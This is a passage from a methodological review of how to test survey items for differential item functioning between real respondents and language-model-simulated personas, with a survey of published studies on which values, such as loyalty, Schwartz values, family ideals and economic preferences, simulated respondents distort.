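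| Source (β₂) | Simulated Democrats answer differently from real Democrats with the same average trait level |
| Trait × source (β₃) | The gap between simulated and real answers changes with the trait |
| Group (β₄) | Real Republicans answer differently from real Democrats with the same trait level |
| Source × group (β₅) | The simulation shifts the item by a different amount for Republicans than for Democrats |

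The last term detects a value that the simulation distorts for one group only. In the earlier example about obeying rules, a linear version of this regression would give β₂ = 0.1, β₄ = 0.3 and β₅ = 0.5.

Leaving out the group terms can make such an error look mild. Suppose simulated and real Democrats answer an item alike, but simulated Republicans have three times the odds of giving a high rating as equally traditional real Republicans. The shift among Republicans is then about 2.6 in absolute size on the delta scale. With equal numbers from each party, an analysis that ignores party would show a shift of about 1.3, which is moderate, for everyone. If the simulation made Democrats' answers too low and Republicans' too high by the same amount, that analysis would show no shift.

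The researcher tests the terms by adding them in steps and checking whether the fit improves more than expected by chance. If the item's relation to the trait also differs between real Democrats and real Republicans, the model needs a trait × group term. Each simulated respondent represents one real person, so the standard errors should account for this pairing.

This works when the researcher can name the group in advance. Wallin and Huang describe tree methods that search recorded characteristics, such as age, religion and region, for splits where an item starts to work differently. A researcher could use them to look for distorted groups that nobody suspected, as long as the significance test accounts for the search. A multilevel model is safer for combinations such as elderly Buddhist women, since a survey may include only a handful of them. It pulls each small group's estimate toward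 the value predicted from the separate effects of age, religion and sex, so a few unusual people do not create a large apparent shift.

### Item response models

Matching scores contain error, which causes more trouble when comparing real people with simulated ones than when comparing most pairs of human groups. Suppose a score equals the trait plus random error with a variance of 0.25 in both sources. The trait averages 0 in both, but its variance is 1 among real people and only 0.25 among simulated ones. A real person who scores 2 then has an expected trait level of 2 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6. A simulated person with the same score has an expected level of 2 × 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25) = 1.0, because error accounts for more of the score when the trait varies less. On an item that works the same way in both groups and has a loading of 0.8, this difference of 0.6 would make the simulated person answer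 about half a point lower on average, and the item would wrongly appear to have DIF.

Item response models avoid this by estimating the trait and the item parameters together. As in the factor model, each source has its own average and variance for the trait. The researcher requires the anchor items to have the same parameters in both sources, then lets the tested item's parameters differ and checks whether the model fits better.

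For rating scales, these models also estimate thresholds. In the commonly used graded response model, a threshold is the trait level at which a person becomes more likely than not to give a particular rating or a higher one. A language model that avoids the bottom of the scale may shift only the lowest threshold, and a single number for the whole item would partly hide that shift.

| Method | When it suits | Main weakness |
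|---|---|---|
| Mantel–Haenszel | Two answer options, modest samples, a first screening | Largely misses differences in loadings |
| Ordinal logistic regression | Rating scales, differences in loadings, comparisons across groups | Treats the matching score as the trait |
| Item response model | Items with unequal loadings, sources with different spread | Needs larger samples and may not converge on narrow data |

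For a values questionnaire, ordinal regression on an estimated trait is a good compromise. The *lordif* software that Briggs describes does this. It estimates each person's trait with an item response model, then runs the regressions to flag items. It gives the flagged items separate parameters for each group, re-estimates the trait, and reruns the regressions until it flags the same items twice in a row.

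### Choosing anchor items

A wrong anchor can make sound items look faulty. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items that differ between two groups by 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 on the logit scale, so only the last two have DIF. If a researcher uses the fifth item as the anchor, its difference is set to 0 and the others fall by 0.8, to −0.8, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.2. The three sound items now seem to have large DIF in the opposite direction, and the second group's average trait level appears 0.8 higher than it is. Both sets of values predict the same answers, so no test of fit can distinguish them.

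An item that works equally well among people in 20 countries may still shift when a language model answers it, for instance because its wording resembles a familiar stereotype. A researcher can choose candidate anchors from items that have worked well among people, but has to check them against the simulated answers too.

The usual check, called purification, starts by matching people on all the items and flagging those that seem to shift. The researcher then removes the flagged items from the matching score and tests every item again, including those just removed, repeating this until the list of flagged items stops changing. In the example with two tradition items that shift in opposite directions, the rest score for the first would include the second, which simulated people endorse too readily. A simulated person with the same rest score as a real person would be slightly less traditional,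 so the first item would seem to shift more than it does. Removing the second item from the score corrects this.

*A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that purification improves detection when most shifts go in the same direction but can reduce it when they are balanced. This is probably because balanced shifts cancel in the total score, so the score was already fair and removing items only makes it less precise. Zwick recommends purification when nothing is known about the likely pattern.

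Using the same answers to select the anchors and then test the items also makes the p-values unreliable. Chen and colleagues explain in *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* that ordinary p-values don't account for the selection. One remedy is to choose the anchors on half of the respondents and test the items on the other half, though this leaves less of the scarce human data for each step.

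Chen and colleagues propose a method that needs no anchors. Among all the versions that predict the same answers, it picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute DIF effects. If all loadings are equal, this sets the median effect to zero. In the five-item example, the median of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 is 0, so the method recovers the true pattern. It also gives valid confidence intervals and p-values if enough items are free of DIF.

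### Many tests and the size of a shift

Testing each of the 21 items in the older European Social Survey scale at the 5% level gives a 66% chance of at least one false alarm if no item has DIF and the tests are independent. Testing the source, trait × source and source × group terms for every item makes 63 tests and raises the chance to 96%. Kim notes in *Controlling Type I Error Rate in Evaluating Differential Item Functioning* that the false-positive rate also depends on questionnaire length and sample size.

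Holm's correction suits a study that will make claims about particular items. It compares the smallest of the 63 p-values with 0.05/63, the next with 0.05/62 and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. For screening, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure misses fewer real shifts because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items rather than the chance of even one.

A statistically significant shift may still be too small to matter. *An Adjustment for Sample Size in DIF Analysis* proposes recalculating the test as if the sample had 100 people, so that an item is significant only if it shifts by roughly half a logit, an odds ratio of about 1.7. In logistic regression, researchers often measure the size of the shift by how much R², a measure of fit, improves when they add the source terms. Wallin and Huang warn against applying one method's cut-off to another.

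For a values researcher, the most useful measure may be the difference in expected ratings between simulated and real people, in points on the original scale. Suppose simulated answers are 0.4 points too high among people one step below the average trait level and 0.4 too low among those one step above. With equal numbers of each, the average error is 0, while the average absolute error is 0.4. Researchers should report both, weighted by how common each trait level is among real people. They can then compare the shift with the difference they want to study. An error of 0.2 points matters little if two parties differ by 1.5 points, but it could account for most of a 0.3-point difference.

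An item that isn't flagged may still have shifted. Zwick found that the ETS rule for large differential item functioning (DIF) often misses it even in large samples, so a confidence interval is more informative than the label "not flagged".

### Problems with simulated respondents

There may be too few simulated people at the extremes to match with real ones. Suppose 1,000 real and 1,000 simulated people have the same average trait level, but the standard deviation is 1 among the real people and 0.5 among the simulated ones. About 134 real people will be more than 1.5 units from the average, compared with about three simulated people. The test then provides almost no evidence about firm traditionalists or firm skeptics, although a regression will still fit a line through that range.

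An answer pattern found among real people can be entirely absent from simulated ones. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, compared 6,245 Korean adults with 1,300 personas played by OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The questions asked what people could do on a computer or phone without help, so they measured skills, not values. On the computer items, 14.2% of real people gave the lowest answer every time, and no persona did. Among people aged 60 or over with at most a primary education, 86.3% of real people did so, and again no persona did.

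Counting the real and simulated people in each stratum shows the problem. The researcher should then restrict the test to the range where both sources have enough people, and report what share of real people fall outside it. Adding personas with more extreme backgrounds is worth trying, but Song and Hong had little success with similar changes. Giving the model details of a real person's access to and use of technology did not restore the low scores, and neither did reversing the order of the answer options or dropping an instruction to avoid stereotypes.

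An item response model can also fail when simulated answers cover too little of the scale. Only 16 of the 9,100 simulated answers to the computer items used the lowest of the four categories, and a model with all four did not converge on the simulated data. Song and Hong therefore estimated the item parameters from people's answers and used them to score both people and simulations. Values researchers can do the same, then look for items on which simulated answers differ from what the human parameters predict. The resulting trait scores are sound only if most of the items have not shifted.

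A method that sets the median shift to zero can fail when most items shift. If three of five items shift by 0.8 and the other two don't shift, the median is 0.8, so the method flags the two items that didn't shift and misses the three that did. Purification fails in a similar way because the shifted items dominate the matching score from the start.

It is a warning sign if purification removes most of the items, or if different anchors flag different items and give different estimates of how traditional the simulated people are. Wallin and Huang call the behavior of anchor-free methods under widespread DIF an unsolved problem, and they recommend reporting how the results vary with the assumptions rather than picking the version that fits best.

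Some comparisons do not need an anchor. If two items have equal loadings, the shift of one relative to the other is the same whichever anchor the researcher chooses. In the example with two tradition items, the simulation moves them apart by about 1.4 logits, but this difference alone does not show which item moved. A researcher can also match each simulated respondent on the trait score of the real person they represent. This method needs no anchor between the sources and shows which answers the simulation gets wrong for which kinds of people, but it cannot distinguish a shifted item from a misjudged trait.

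*Repeated personas.* In the earlier example, 1,000 answers from 50 personas carried about as much information as answers from 62 people. If runs of the same persona are still as similar after matching, a test that compares these 1,000 answers with answers from 1,000 real people, treating every answer as independent, will flag about half of the items that have no DIF.

A researcher can check for this by repeating the test with one run per persona. If most of the flags disappear while the estimated shifts stay about the same size, the repeated runs probably produced the flags. If the main analysis keeps all the runs, the researcher should resample whole personas when calculating standard errors.

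Suppose a simulated person rates all 21 value items 5, and a real person rates them all 3. After within-person centering, both score 0 on tradition, so the researcher would treat them as a match. But their raw ratings differ by two points on every item, so all 21 items would appear to have differential item functioning (DIF).

Centering the tested item as well causes a different problem, because it can hide differential item functioning (DIF). Each person's centered ratings add up to zero, so people with the same total on the other 20 items must have the same centered answer to the tested item. A test that matched people on that total could therefore never find DIF. Matching only on the other items that measure the same value reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

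To check whether centering spreads error between items, the researcher can add one point to a single item in the simulated data and rerun the test. If it does, items for unrelated values will start to shift too. DIF tests should use raw ratings to avoid this. If simulated people rate everything higher, the researcher can add each person's average rating on items for other values to the regression and see which shifts remain.

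Matching on a single trait carries a related risk. *Answering the persona, not the person* found that simulated answers to its 15 attitude questions varied along about five effective dimensions, compared with nearly ten for real people. If real answers to the tradition items reflect both religion and family custom, while simulated answers reflect one general conservatism, two people with the same score may differ on religion. A religious item would then show DIF even if it worked normally among people matched on both traits. If the questionnaire has enough items, this explanation can be tested by matching on separate scores for religion and custom.

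### Published comparisons

The most detailed published DIF comparison of people and language models used right-or-wrong questions. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) gave six chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a 22-item chemistry test that 931 high school students had taken. The study also used the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam with over 4,800 examinees. The chatbots answered without personas, so the results are not evidence about simulated people's values, but the same procedure would work for simulated people.

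Zeinfeld and colleagues matched people and chatbots on rest scores and removed people whose scores fell outside the chatbots' range. The logistic method flagged an item if the source terms were significant and raised R² by at least 0.035.

| Items flagged | Chemistry test (22 items) | Entrance exam (40 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Mantel–Haenszel | 17 | 29 |
| Logistic regression | 10 | 10 |

If the Mantel–Haenszel results are right, most items in both tests shifted, so the rest scores used for matching were unsound. The researchers did not purify those scores.

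The two methods also disagree about the direction of the difference. Mantel–Haenszel flagged all 20 items that logistic regression had found, but on every one, one method shows a chatbot advantage and the other shows a disadvantage. Zeinfeld and colleagues treat part of this as statistical noise, but a reversed sign in the Mantel–Haenszel results is a more likely explanation. In the chemistry test, the raw scores agree with the logistic regression results on all ten items. On question 16, for example, 92% of chatbot answers and 43% of student answers were correct, which logistic regression shows as a chatbot advantage and Mantel–Haenszel as a disadvantage.

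To estimate false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random samples of students 50 times and reran both methods. On the entrance exam, Mantel–Haenszel produced 67 false flags in 2,000 tests, or 3.4%, which is below the 5% its significance level allows, though the researchers concluded that it was too noisy to use alone. Logistic regression produced none on that exam, but it falsely flagged three chemistry items in more than 10% of the runs. All three correlated weakly with the rest of the test, at 0.11 or below, so the researchers advise using logistic regression only on items with a correlation of at least 0.20.

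This check could not reveal a serious problem with counting repeated runs as separate students. The 120 chatbot "students" were 20 runs of each of six chatbots, while every student in the replacement samples was a different person. A check that repeated the answers of six students 20 times each, with as much variation as the chatbots showed between runs, would probably have produced many more false flags. Pooling the chatbots is also a problem because the older and newer ones formed two separate clusters of ability. A study of simulated respondents should test each language model separately.

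Two chemistry experts then read the items flagged by logistic regression. The chatbots did better than equally able students on questions that students often get wrong because of a common misconception, such as whether table salt consists of atoms or ions. They did worse on questions with incomplete diagrams or wording that implied something without stating it. The experts knew the direction of each difference and did not examine unflagged items, so their explanations are hypotheses. In a values study, reviewers should judge a mixture of flagged and unflagged items without knowing which are which.

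*Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, presented at an education research conference in April 2026, is closer to a survey. It had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude answer the CES-D, a questionnaire about symptoms of depression, as demographically distinct personas. Using an item response model, it found differential item functioning by gender in the simulated answers, but the pattern didn't match human data. For example, if equally depressed women and men differ in how readily they report crying, a faithful simulation should show that difference on the same item and in the same direction.

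This kind of disagreement would appear in the source × group term of the regression above. The abstract reports no effect sizes and suggests that the apparent bias may come more from sampling variation than from the items' wording, so chance could account for some of the mismatch. Even so, the result is a reason not to use simulated men and women to screen a questionnaire for gender bias, because they may flag the wrong items. AIR, a US research organization, is studying whether language models reproduce known measurement bias between human groups, but has not posted results.

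No published study appears to have tested value items for DIF between real and simulated people. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* provides the nearest evidence, using US data from the World Values Survey and two open-weight models. Adding a persona barely changed how well the models matched people on most items, but it distorted answers to a few questions, and answers for underrepresented subgroups, much more than the rest. Item-level tests and a source × group term are most useful when distortions are concentrated in this way. But without matching real and simulated people on the trait, nobody can tell whether those questions shifted or the models misjudged how strongly people in those subgroups hold the value.

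## Which values and populations are distorted in simulated surveys

Studies of particular values have used simpler comparisons than DIF tests. These comparisons can show errors in a group's average, spread or distance from other groups, but they rarely show whether an item's meaning has changed, which can cause any of these errors.

### Moral foundations

Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the MFQ-2 to six open models, a small and a large version each of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and compared their answers with those of people in 19 countries. The persona named only a country, and each model answered 50 times per country. Those 50 answers come from one simulated person, so their spread doesn't measure disagreement among people in that country.

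Real people's answers differed most between countries on loyalty, authority and purity. Llama 3.1 8B understated the differences between countries, most clearly for loyalty and authority. Mistral 7B's averages had a similar error for every country. Its country averages were further apart than Llama's, but naming a different country had a statistically significant effect on only 2 of the 36 items, so most of that variation was probably random differences between runs.

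Münker concludes that language models homogenize moral diversity, but this depends on the model. The country in the prompt had a significant effect on 21 items for Llama 3.1 8B and on 34 for Qwen 2.5 7B, which was also the closest to human answers overall. A significant effect means that the answers changed with the country, but they may not have moved toward the answers of people who live there. Larger models were not consistently more accurate. The large Mistral was much closer to human answers than the small one (a distance of 1.04 against 3.49), while the large Qwen was further away than the small one (1.14 against 0.82).

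Japan had the largest errors, with an average distance of 2.97 across the six models. The distance for Llama 3.3 70B was 4.34, but two answers on a five-point scale can differ by at most 4. The measure therefore probably adds up errors over several foundations, and it is safer to use it for ranking than as points on the scale. Münker reports that the models represented Western countries better. Belgium fits this pattern, but the small Qwen model came very close to South Africans (0.38) and the large one to Nigerians (0.54).

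These country results could partly be artefacts of the questionnaire. Münker compared averages and variances, which can't show whether the items work the same way in all 19 countries. If Japanese respondents use the rating scale differently from Belgians, some of the error for Japan reflects that difference and not moral judgments. The fairness results are also unclear, because Münker describes the MFQ-2 as having one foundation for fairness and one for liberty, but it measures equality and proportionality separately and has no liberty items.

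*Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models exaggerate the positions of Democrats and Republicans. It used the older moral foundations questionnaire, with answers from 919 people whose party was known, and ten policy questions from the American National Election Studies. Six models, including GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Qwen2.5-72B, placed each party on the same scales that real Democrats and Republicans had used to place themselves.

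The researchers describe exaggeration with a formula in which γ (gamma) measures its strength:

predicted Republican average = (1 + γ) × real Republican average − γ × real Democratic average

Suppose Republicans place themselves at 5 on average on a seven-point scale and Democrats at 3. If γ is 0, the model correctly places Republicans at 5. If γ is 0.5, it places them at 1.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 3 = 6. Republicans really are higher on the scale, but the predicted gap is too wide.

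Jeoung and colleagues suggest that this happens because models, like people, give too much weight to answers that distinguish one group from another. If 10% of Republicans and 2% of Democrats choose 7, that answer is five times as common among Republicans, even though 90% of them choose something else. A model that treats 7 as the typical Republican answer will overestimate the Republican average.

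On the policy questions, the models placed the parties at more extreme positions than members placed themselves. That alone is weak evidence of exaggeration, because a party's official position can be more extreme than its members' views. But the models also exaggerated the parties' positions more than real people did when placing them, which is a fairer comparison. No model had to answer as a party member, so the study doesn't show that a simulated Republican would make the same error. Better evidence for that is the earlier finding by Bang and colleagues that demographic personas made the gap between the parties too wide.

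The best-documented errors in simulated people are on loyalty and authority, where one small model made the differences between countries too small. For US parties, the main error is that the simulated differences are too large. These findings are compatible, because a model may have trained on much more text about how Republicans differ from Democrats than about how Belgians differ from Japanese on loyalty.

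### Schwartz values

*Teaching Values to Machines* tested whether seven open models reproduce the oppositions between values in Schwartz's theory and the links between values and behavior. Each prompt told the model to imagine being a person who cares greatly about one of the ten values, and included a short description of that value taken from Schwartz's work. The prompts contained no demographic facts. The models answered each prompt 100 times, and the researchers combined the answers into simulated populations.

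The simulations preserved the opposition between values. In Qwen3-235B, for example, conservation correlated negatively with openness to change, and self-enhancement correlated negatively with concern for others. These correlations used the model's agreement with statements about politics, religion, ethics and personality, so they did not depend only on the value questionnaire. For the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, the researchers mapped the ten values by their correlations and measured how well the map matched a human one. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, depending on the model and the mix of simulated people.

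This evidence is weaker than it seems. The prompt names the value and describes it in the theory's own terms, so a model can produce the opposition by matching portraits to the description. The researchers also rotated and rescaled the simulated map to fit the human one as closely as possible before comparing them, so the score measures whether the values are in the right places relative to each other, but not whether their correlations have the right strength.

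The researchers then correlated each value with each behavior in the simulated population and compared the pattern with published human correlations. The behaviors were questionnaire answers and choices in hypothetical situations, such as dividing money between oneself and a charity.

| Behavior | Average agreement with the human pattern |
|---|---|
| Choices in a charity game | .78 |
| Everyday actions that express a value | .73 |
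| Personality traits | .64 |
| Choice of causes to donate to | .45 |
| Helping and sharing | .39 |

Values therefore still predict behavior in roughly the right direction, but less reliably for donations and helping. One model, Llama-3-8B, scored −.04 on helping and sharing. These scores also don't measure how strongly values and behavior are linked. If three human correlations are .10, .20 and −.15, and the simulated ones are .40, .80 and −.60, the agreement is a perfect 1.00 even though the simulated correlations are four times as strong. A researcher who used such a simulation to choose a sample size would recruit far too few people.

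When the researchers gave models a completed value questionnaire instead of naming the dominant value, average agreement on behavior fell from .59 to .42. Some models did as well with the questionnaire, but others did much worse. Real surveys provide people's ratings rather than a one-sentence description of their main value, so the lower figure may be closer to what most researchers would get.

The simulated populations also have an unrealistic spread. *Teaching Values to Machines* cites research in which up to 53% of people had no single dominant value, but its prompts could only simulate people who had one. The closest match to the human map came from filling that 53% with answers from a model with no value prompt. This makes the population more realistic on average, but the same default model then simulates everyone in that group.

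*Age, politics, sex and education.* Song and colleagues used seven open models to compare demographic personas with real groups in the European Social Survey. Similarity on the questionnaire averaged .60 but varied widely between groups. In this table, 1 means the same pattern as among real people, and 0 means no relation.

| Persona | Similarity to the real group's pattern (40 items) |
|---|---|
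| Aged 20–39 | .95 |
| Aged 80 or over | .89 |
| Left-wing | .86 |
| Right-wing | .70 |
| Male | .68 |
| No university degree | .53 |
| University degree | .10 |
| Female | .06 |

The models reproduced the pattern well for age and politics but barely for women and graduates. With the 21-item version of the questionnaire, the score for graduates was −.42, so the values tended to move in the wrong direction. On average, the changes were also more than three times as large as the real differences.

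Some of this error may arise because Song and colleagues measured each change from the model's default answers, whereas a real group's difference is relative to other people. If a model's default values already resemble those of graduates, adding "university degree" to the prompt will change little, and the small remaining changes could go in any direction. Subtracting one persona's answers from those of its opposite, such as male from female, would avoid this problem because the default cancels out.

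The same study has the best evidence of an error in item meaning. The personas' effects on the questionnaire did not carry over to how likely models were to write everyday replies expressing the same values. For right-wing personas, the similarity was .70 on the questionnaire but −.69 on the replies. Real people's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they identified with. The items may therefore measure a general priority in people but only a response to recognizable wording in models, though the two tasks differed enough that this isn't certain.

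In *Beyond words*, Chulvi, Ángel Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play people in a wide range of social positions and answer questionnaires on basic psychological needs and human values. They included a new scale so that the model could not rely on published results. GPT-4o was consistent on both the established and the new scale, which the researchers attribute to implicit theories about how a person with given characteristics would answer. But a model that stereotyped people, for example by applying the same wrong theory to every older woman, would also be consistent.

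*Beyond Words*, a summary of the study by the company Symanto, gives the number of personas as 7,290 and reports that the model underrepresented minority worldviews and values related to social change. Underrepresenting these views distorts both the average and the spread of the simulated responses. "Social change" isn't one of Schwartz's ten values, so it could refer to universalism, self-direction or both.

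None of this establishes whether simulated people rate tradition, conformity, security, power or hedonism too high or too low on average. *Teaching Values to Machines* and Song and colleagues both combine the ten values into one score for each comparison. A simulation could score well on such a measure and still rate everyone half a point too high on tradition. The human benchmark also has limits. Davidov and colleagues found unequal intercepts across countries, so a country difference in average tradition may come partly from the survey items rather than from people's values.

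### Family ideals in China and the United States

A factorial survey avoids some of these measurement problems. Respondents rate short descriptions, called vignettes, in which the researcher varies several features at random. If people rate families with good communication a point higher than otherwise similar families with poor communication, that point measures how much communication matters to them. Someone who rates everything half a point too high does so in both cases, so the error cancels out when the ratings are compared.

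*AI as Respondent* (Peng, Aassve and Cavalli, 2026) compares language models with human respondents on two vignette surveys about what makes an ideal family, one of 5,186 people in China and the other of 5,906 in the United States. The researchers built personas from the respondents' profiles and gave GPT-4, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek the original vignettes and rating instructions. They ran DeepSeek in both English and Chinese.

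The models got the direction and ranking of the effects broadly right. Like people, they gave higher ratings to families with better communication, more respect in the community and higher incomes. But they put too much weight on harmonious relationships and respect, as if these were moral requirements for a good family. A comparison of average ratings could miss this error in the strength of a value judgment.

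The simulated ratings also varied too little. Their variance was between 1.1 and 2.1, compared with 2.4 to 2.6 for people, so the models' standard deviation was about two-thirds to nine-tenths of the human one. Men and women in the real surveys responded differently to the vignettes, but the simulations did not reproduce that pattern. A policymaker relying on the simulations would overestimate agreement about family life and could miss a disagreement between men and women.

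Differences in how Chinese and American respondents use the rating scale are unlikely to explain the excess weight on harmony if they only raise or lower all of a person's ratings. They could explain part of it if people in one country spread their ratings over more of the scale, because this makes every effect larger. The narrow spread of the simulated ratings should have made effects smaller, so it can't by itself account for the inflated effects.

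### Economic preferences in 74 countries

The Global Preference Survey (GPS) measures patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, positive reciprocity (returning favors) and negative reciprocity (punishing unfair treatment). Most of these are not value judgments in Schwartz's sense, although altruism and reciprocity come close. The survey is useful here because it covers many countries that studies of simulated people usually leave out.

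*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* simulated about 70,000 survey respondents in 74 countries, each with a persona that gave the real person's age, gender, region, country and self-rated cognitive skill. The model received each question separately, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. Six of the eight simulations used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini, two Gemini Flash models and DeepSeek V3, and the other two used GPT-4o mini. Prompts were in the local language, except in one of the GPT-4o mini simulations, where they were all in English.

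Simulated preferences matched those of real individuals positively but weakly. Within countries, the correlation was positive in 84.6% of cases, where each case is one preference in one country with one model. For trust, the figure was 50.7%, about what chance would produce. Controlling for age, gender and cognitive skill reduced the average association between simulated and real preferences by 78%, so the simulated answers added little to what a regression on the same facts would predict.

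*Gender.* Real women scored 0.10 higher than real men on the survey's standardized measure of altruism. In seven of the eight simulations, the gap was between 0.24 and 0.45. For trust, the real gap was 0.07, and the simulated gap was between 0.19 and 0.44 in seven of the eight. The simulated gaps are in the right direction but several times too wide. If the researchers standardized real and simulated answers separately, flattening could explain part of this, because dividing by a standard deviation that is too small makes a gap look larger.

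The researchers also report that models exaggerate women's altruism and trust more in countries with stronger gender stereotypes, and suggest that the models encode local gender norms. The data support a simpler explanation for most models. The researchers measure bias as the simulated gender gap minus the real one, and real gaps in the GPS are smaller in poorer and less equal countries. A model that used the same wide gap everywhere would therefore seem more biased in those countries, even if it encoded nothing about local norms. Consistent with this, the simulated gaps showed no clear relation to stereotypes, except in the English version of GPT-4o mini.

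The simulations did much worse at the country level than at the individual level. Among real people, a country's average patience correlates at .63 with its income per person. The simulated correlations ranged from −.29 to .29. Of 35 country-level findings from earlier research with the GPS, GPT-4o reproduced 13, the best result, and GPT-4o mini reproduced only one. At the individual level, the simulations reproduced between 9 and 14 of 18 findings. A model can simulate young people as taking more risks than old people in every country and still get wrong which countries are more patient than others.

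GPT-4o mini reproduced seven country-level findings when all prompts were in English. Comparing this run with the local-language run does not isolate the effect of language, because a programming error affected the local-language run. On questions with a scale from 0 to 10, the software treated an answer of 0 as missing and repeated the question until the model gave a different number. The researchers fixed this error before the English run.

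The individual match was better in richer countries with more digital infrastructure, but was not clearly related to population or the number of internet users. This may reflect the amount and quality of text about a country, and may also reflect the survey itself. The GPS questions were first validated in Germany, according to *Measuring Economic Preferences with Surveys and Behavioral Experiments* (2025). Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues, in *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe*, repeated the validation with almost 2,000 people in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States. Many questions predicted how people acted when real money was at stake, but the link varied in strength and was not always large.

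Some of the simulations' failures at the country level may therefore be failures to reproduce measurement error. Trust is the most doubtful case because the survey measures it with a single statement, that people have only the best intentions, which makes it impossible to test measurement invariance. Differences between countries in how the questions work are less likely to explain the exaggerated gender gaps within countries, though men and women could still interpret a question differently.

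### What models answer without a persona

Studies of default answers show which values a model favors when it isn't given a persona. Those values may remain in its answers if a persona has too little effect, but these studies are not evidence about simulated people.

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models rate 116 short descriptions of wrongdoing from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). A nationally representative sample of Americans had rated the same descriptions. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity (purity) less severely. The largest difference was for loyalty violations, such as an employee joking with competitors about the company's bad year, and it was especially large in OpenAI's models.

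For most developers, larger and more capable models were further from the human average. The newest models date from early 2025, so the trend may not have continued. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train models to value, but did not test this. Differences between countries in how the items work can't explain the shift in the average, because all the human judgments come from one country. Differences in how people and models read an item still could. For example, if a model imagines the employee's remark as a harmless joke and a person imagines a leak of company secrets, their different judgments don't necessarily mean that the model is less loyal.

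Wightman and colleagues compared the default answers of ten commercial models with those of 50,116 people in the 30 countries of the European Social Survey's eleventh round. To score alignment on a question, they divided the distance between the person's answer and the model's by the number of answer options, then subtracted the result from 1. The average score over all questions ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 and a version of Mistral Medium 3.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7.

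The score favors models that choose the middle of the scale. If people's answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that always answers 3 scores 0.76 and one that always answers 1 scores 0.60, although neither represents the population. Wightman and colleagues singled out the two highest-scoring models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, for tending to choose the midpoint. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model's answers reflect people's values.

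Differences between groups are more informative, because every group is compared with the same model answers. The models' answers were closest to those of richer, more educated and less religious people. Among religious groups, Muslims were furthest from the models, scoring 0.035 below the average. The largest gap was between countries. Sweden scored 0.09 higher than Bulgaria, a little under half a point on a five-point question. Women scored only 0.01 higher than men. Reweighting the samples so that all countries had a similar mix of ages, incomes and religions barely reduced the differences between countries.

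These figures mix values with opinions on subjects such as gender equality and same-sex couples, and some of the religious differences probably come from those questions. On the 21 Schwartz items alone, country explained much less of the variation in people's scores for most models. Country could matter even less than this suggests, because the items have unequal intercepts. Wightman and colleagues also checked whether some groups chose more extreme answers. Extreme answering did not explain the main patterns, but it could account for part of them, especially in the two models that favor the midpoint.

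Default answers also don't show which Schwartz values are too high or too low. In Song and colleagues' study, models without a persona rated benevolence and universalism high and power low, as many people do. When the researchers instead measured which everyday replies the models were likely to write, power ranked higher and hedonism lower in all eight models. Whether models appear to undervalue power therefore depends on how researchers measure their values.

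*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) reports a more favorable result. GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans chose between pairs of life stories, and the model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The model and the people also placed similar value on several features of a life. This is good evidence about averages, but we should expect the same predictive success from a model whose answers never varied, because always giving the majority's answer predicts individuals better than giving a realistic mix of answers does.

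### Distortions by value and population

The studies disagree most about whether models exaggerate or understate differences between groups. Models exaggerated the differences between US parties, and between men and women on altruism. They understated the differences between countries on loyalty and authority, and between men and women on family ideals. The groups, questions and models all differ, so researchers cannot apply a single correction to every simulated survey.

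In *Synthetic social data*, Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025) compared simulated data on social values from six models with human surveys in the United Kingdom, Argentina, the United States and China. They concluded that even a small, skewed sample of real people may be more reliable than simulated data.

The table separates simulated people from default answers and states the kind of error in each case.

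| Value | Population | Direction and kind of error | Evidence and models | Disagreements and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With a persona or named group** | | | | |
| Loyalty, authority | 19 countries | Group gap: too narrow | Münker; clearest in Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B did vary its answers by country; the questionnaire may not be invariant |
| Moral foundations overall | Japan | Average: furthest from people, direction unclear | Münker; six open models | Could partly reflect how people use the scale |
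| Policy positions | US parties | Group gap: too wide | Jeoung and colleagues; six models | Models placed the parties and did not answer as members |
| Ten Schwartz values | People with one dominant value | Opposition between values survives; spread unrealistic | *Teaching Values to Machines*; seven open models | Strength of the opposition unknown; the prompt names the value |
| Ten Schwartz values | Age, political, gender and education groups in Europe | Group gap: too wide, with the wrong pattern for women and graduates; possible change in item meaning | Song and colleagues; seven open models | Everyday replies do not show the same changes |
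| Tradition, conformity, security, power, hedonism | Any simulated group | Average: unknown | No clear evidence for separate values | Needs a comparison of each value on an invariant scale |
| Social change, minority worldviews | Wide range of personas | Average and spread: too rare | Chulvi and colleagues, as summarized by Symanto; GPT-4o | Unclear which Schwartz values this affects |
| Harmony and respect in families | China, United States | Average weight: too high; spread: too small; gender gap: lost | Peng and colleagues; GPT-4, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5, DeepSeek | Scale use could affect the size of effects |
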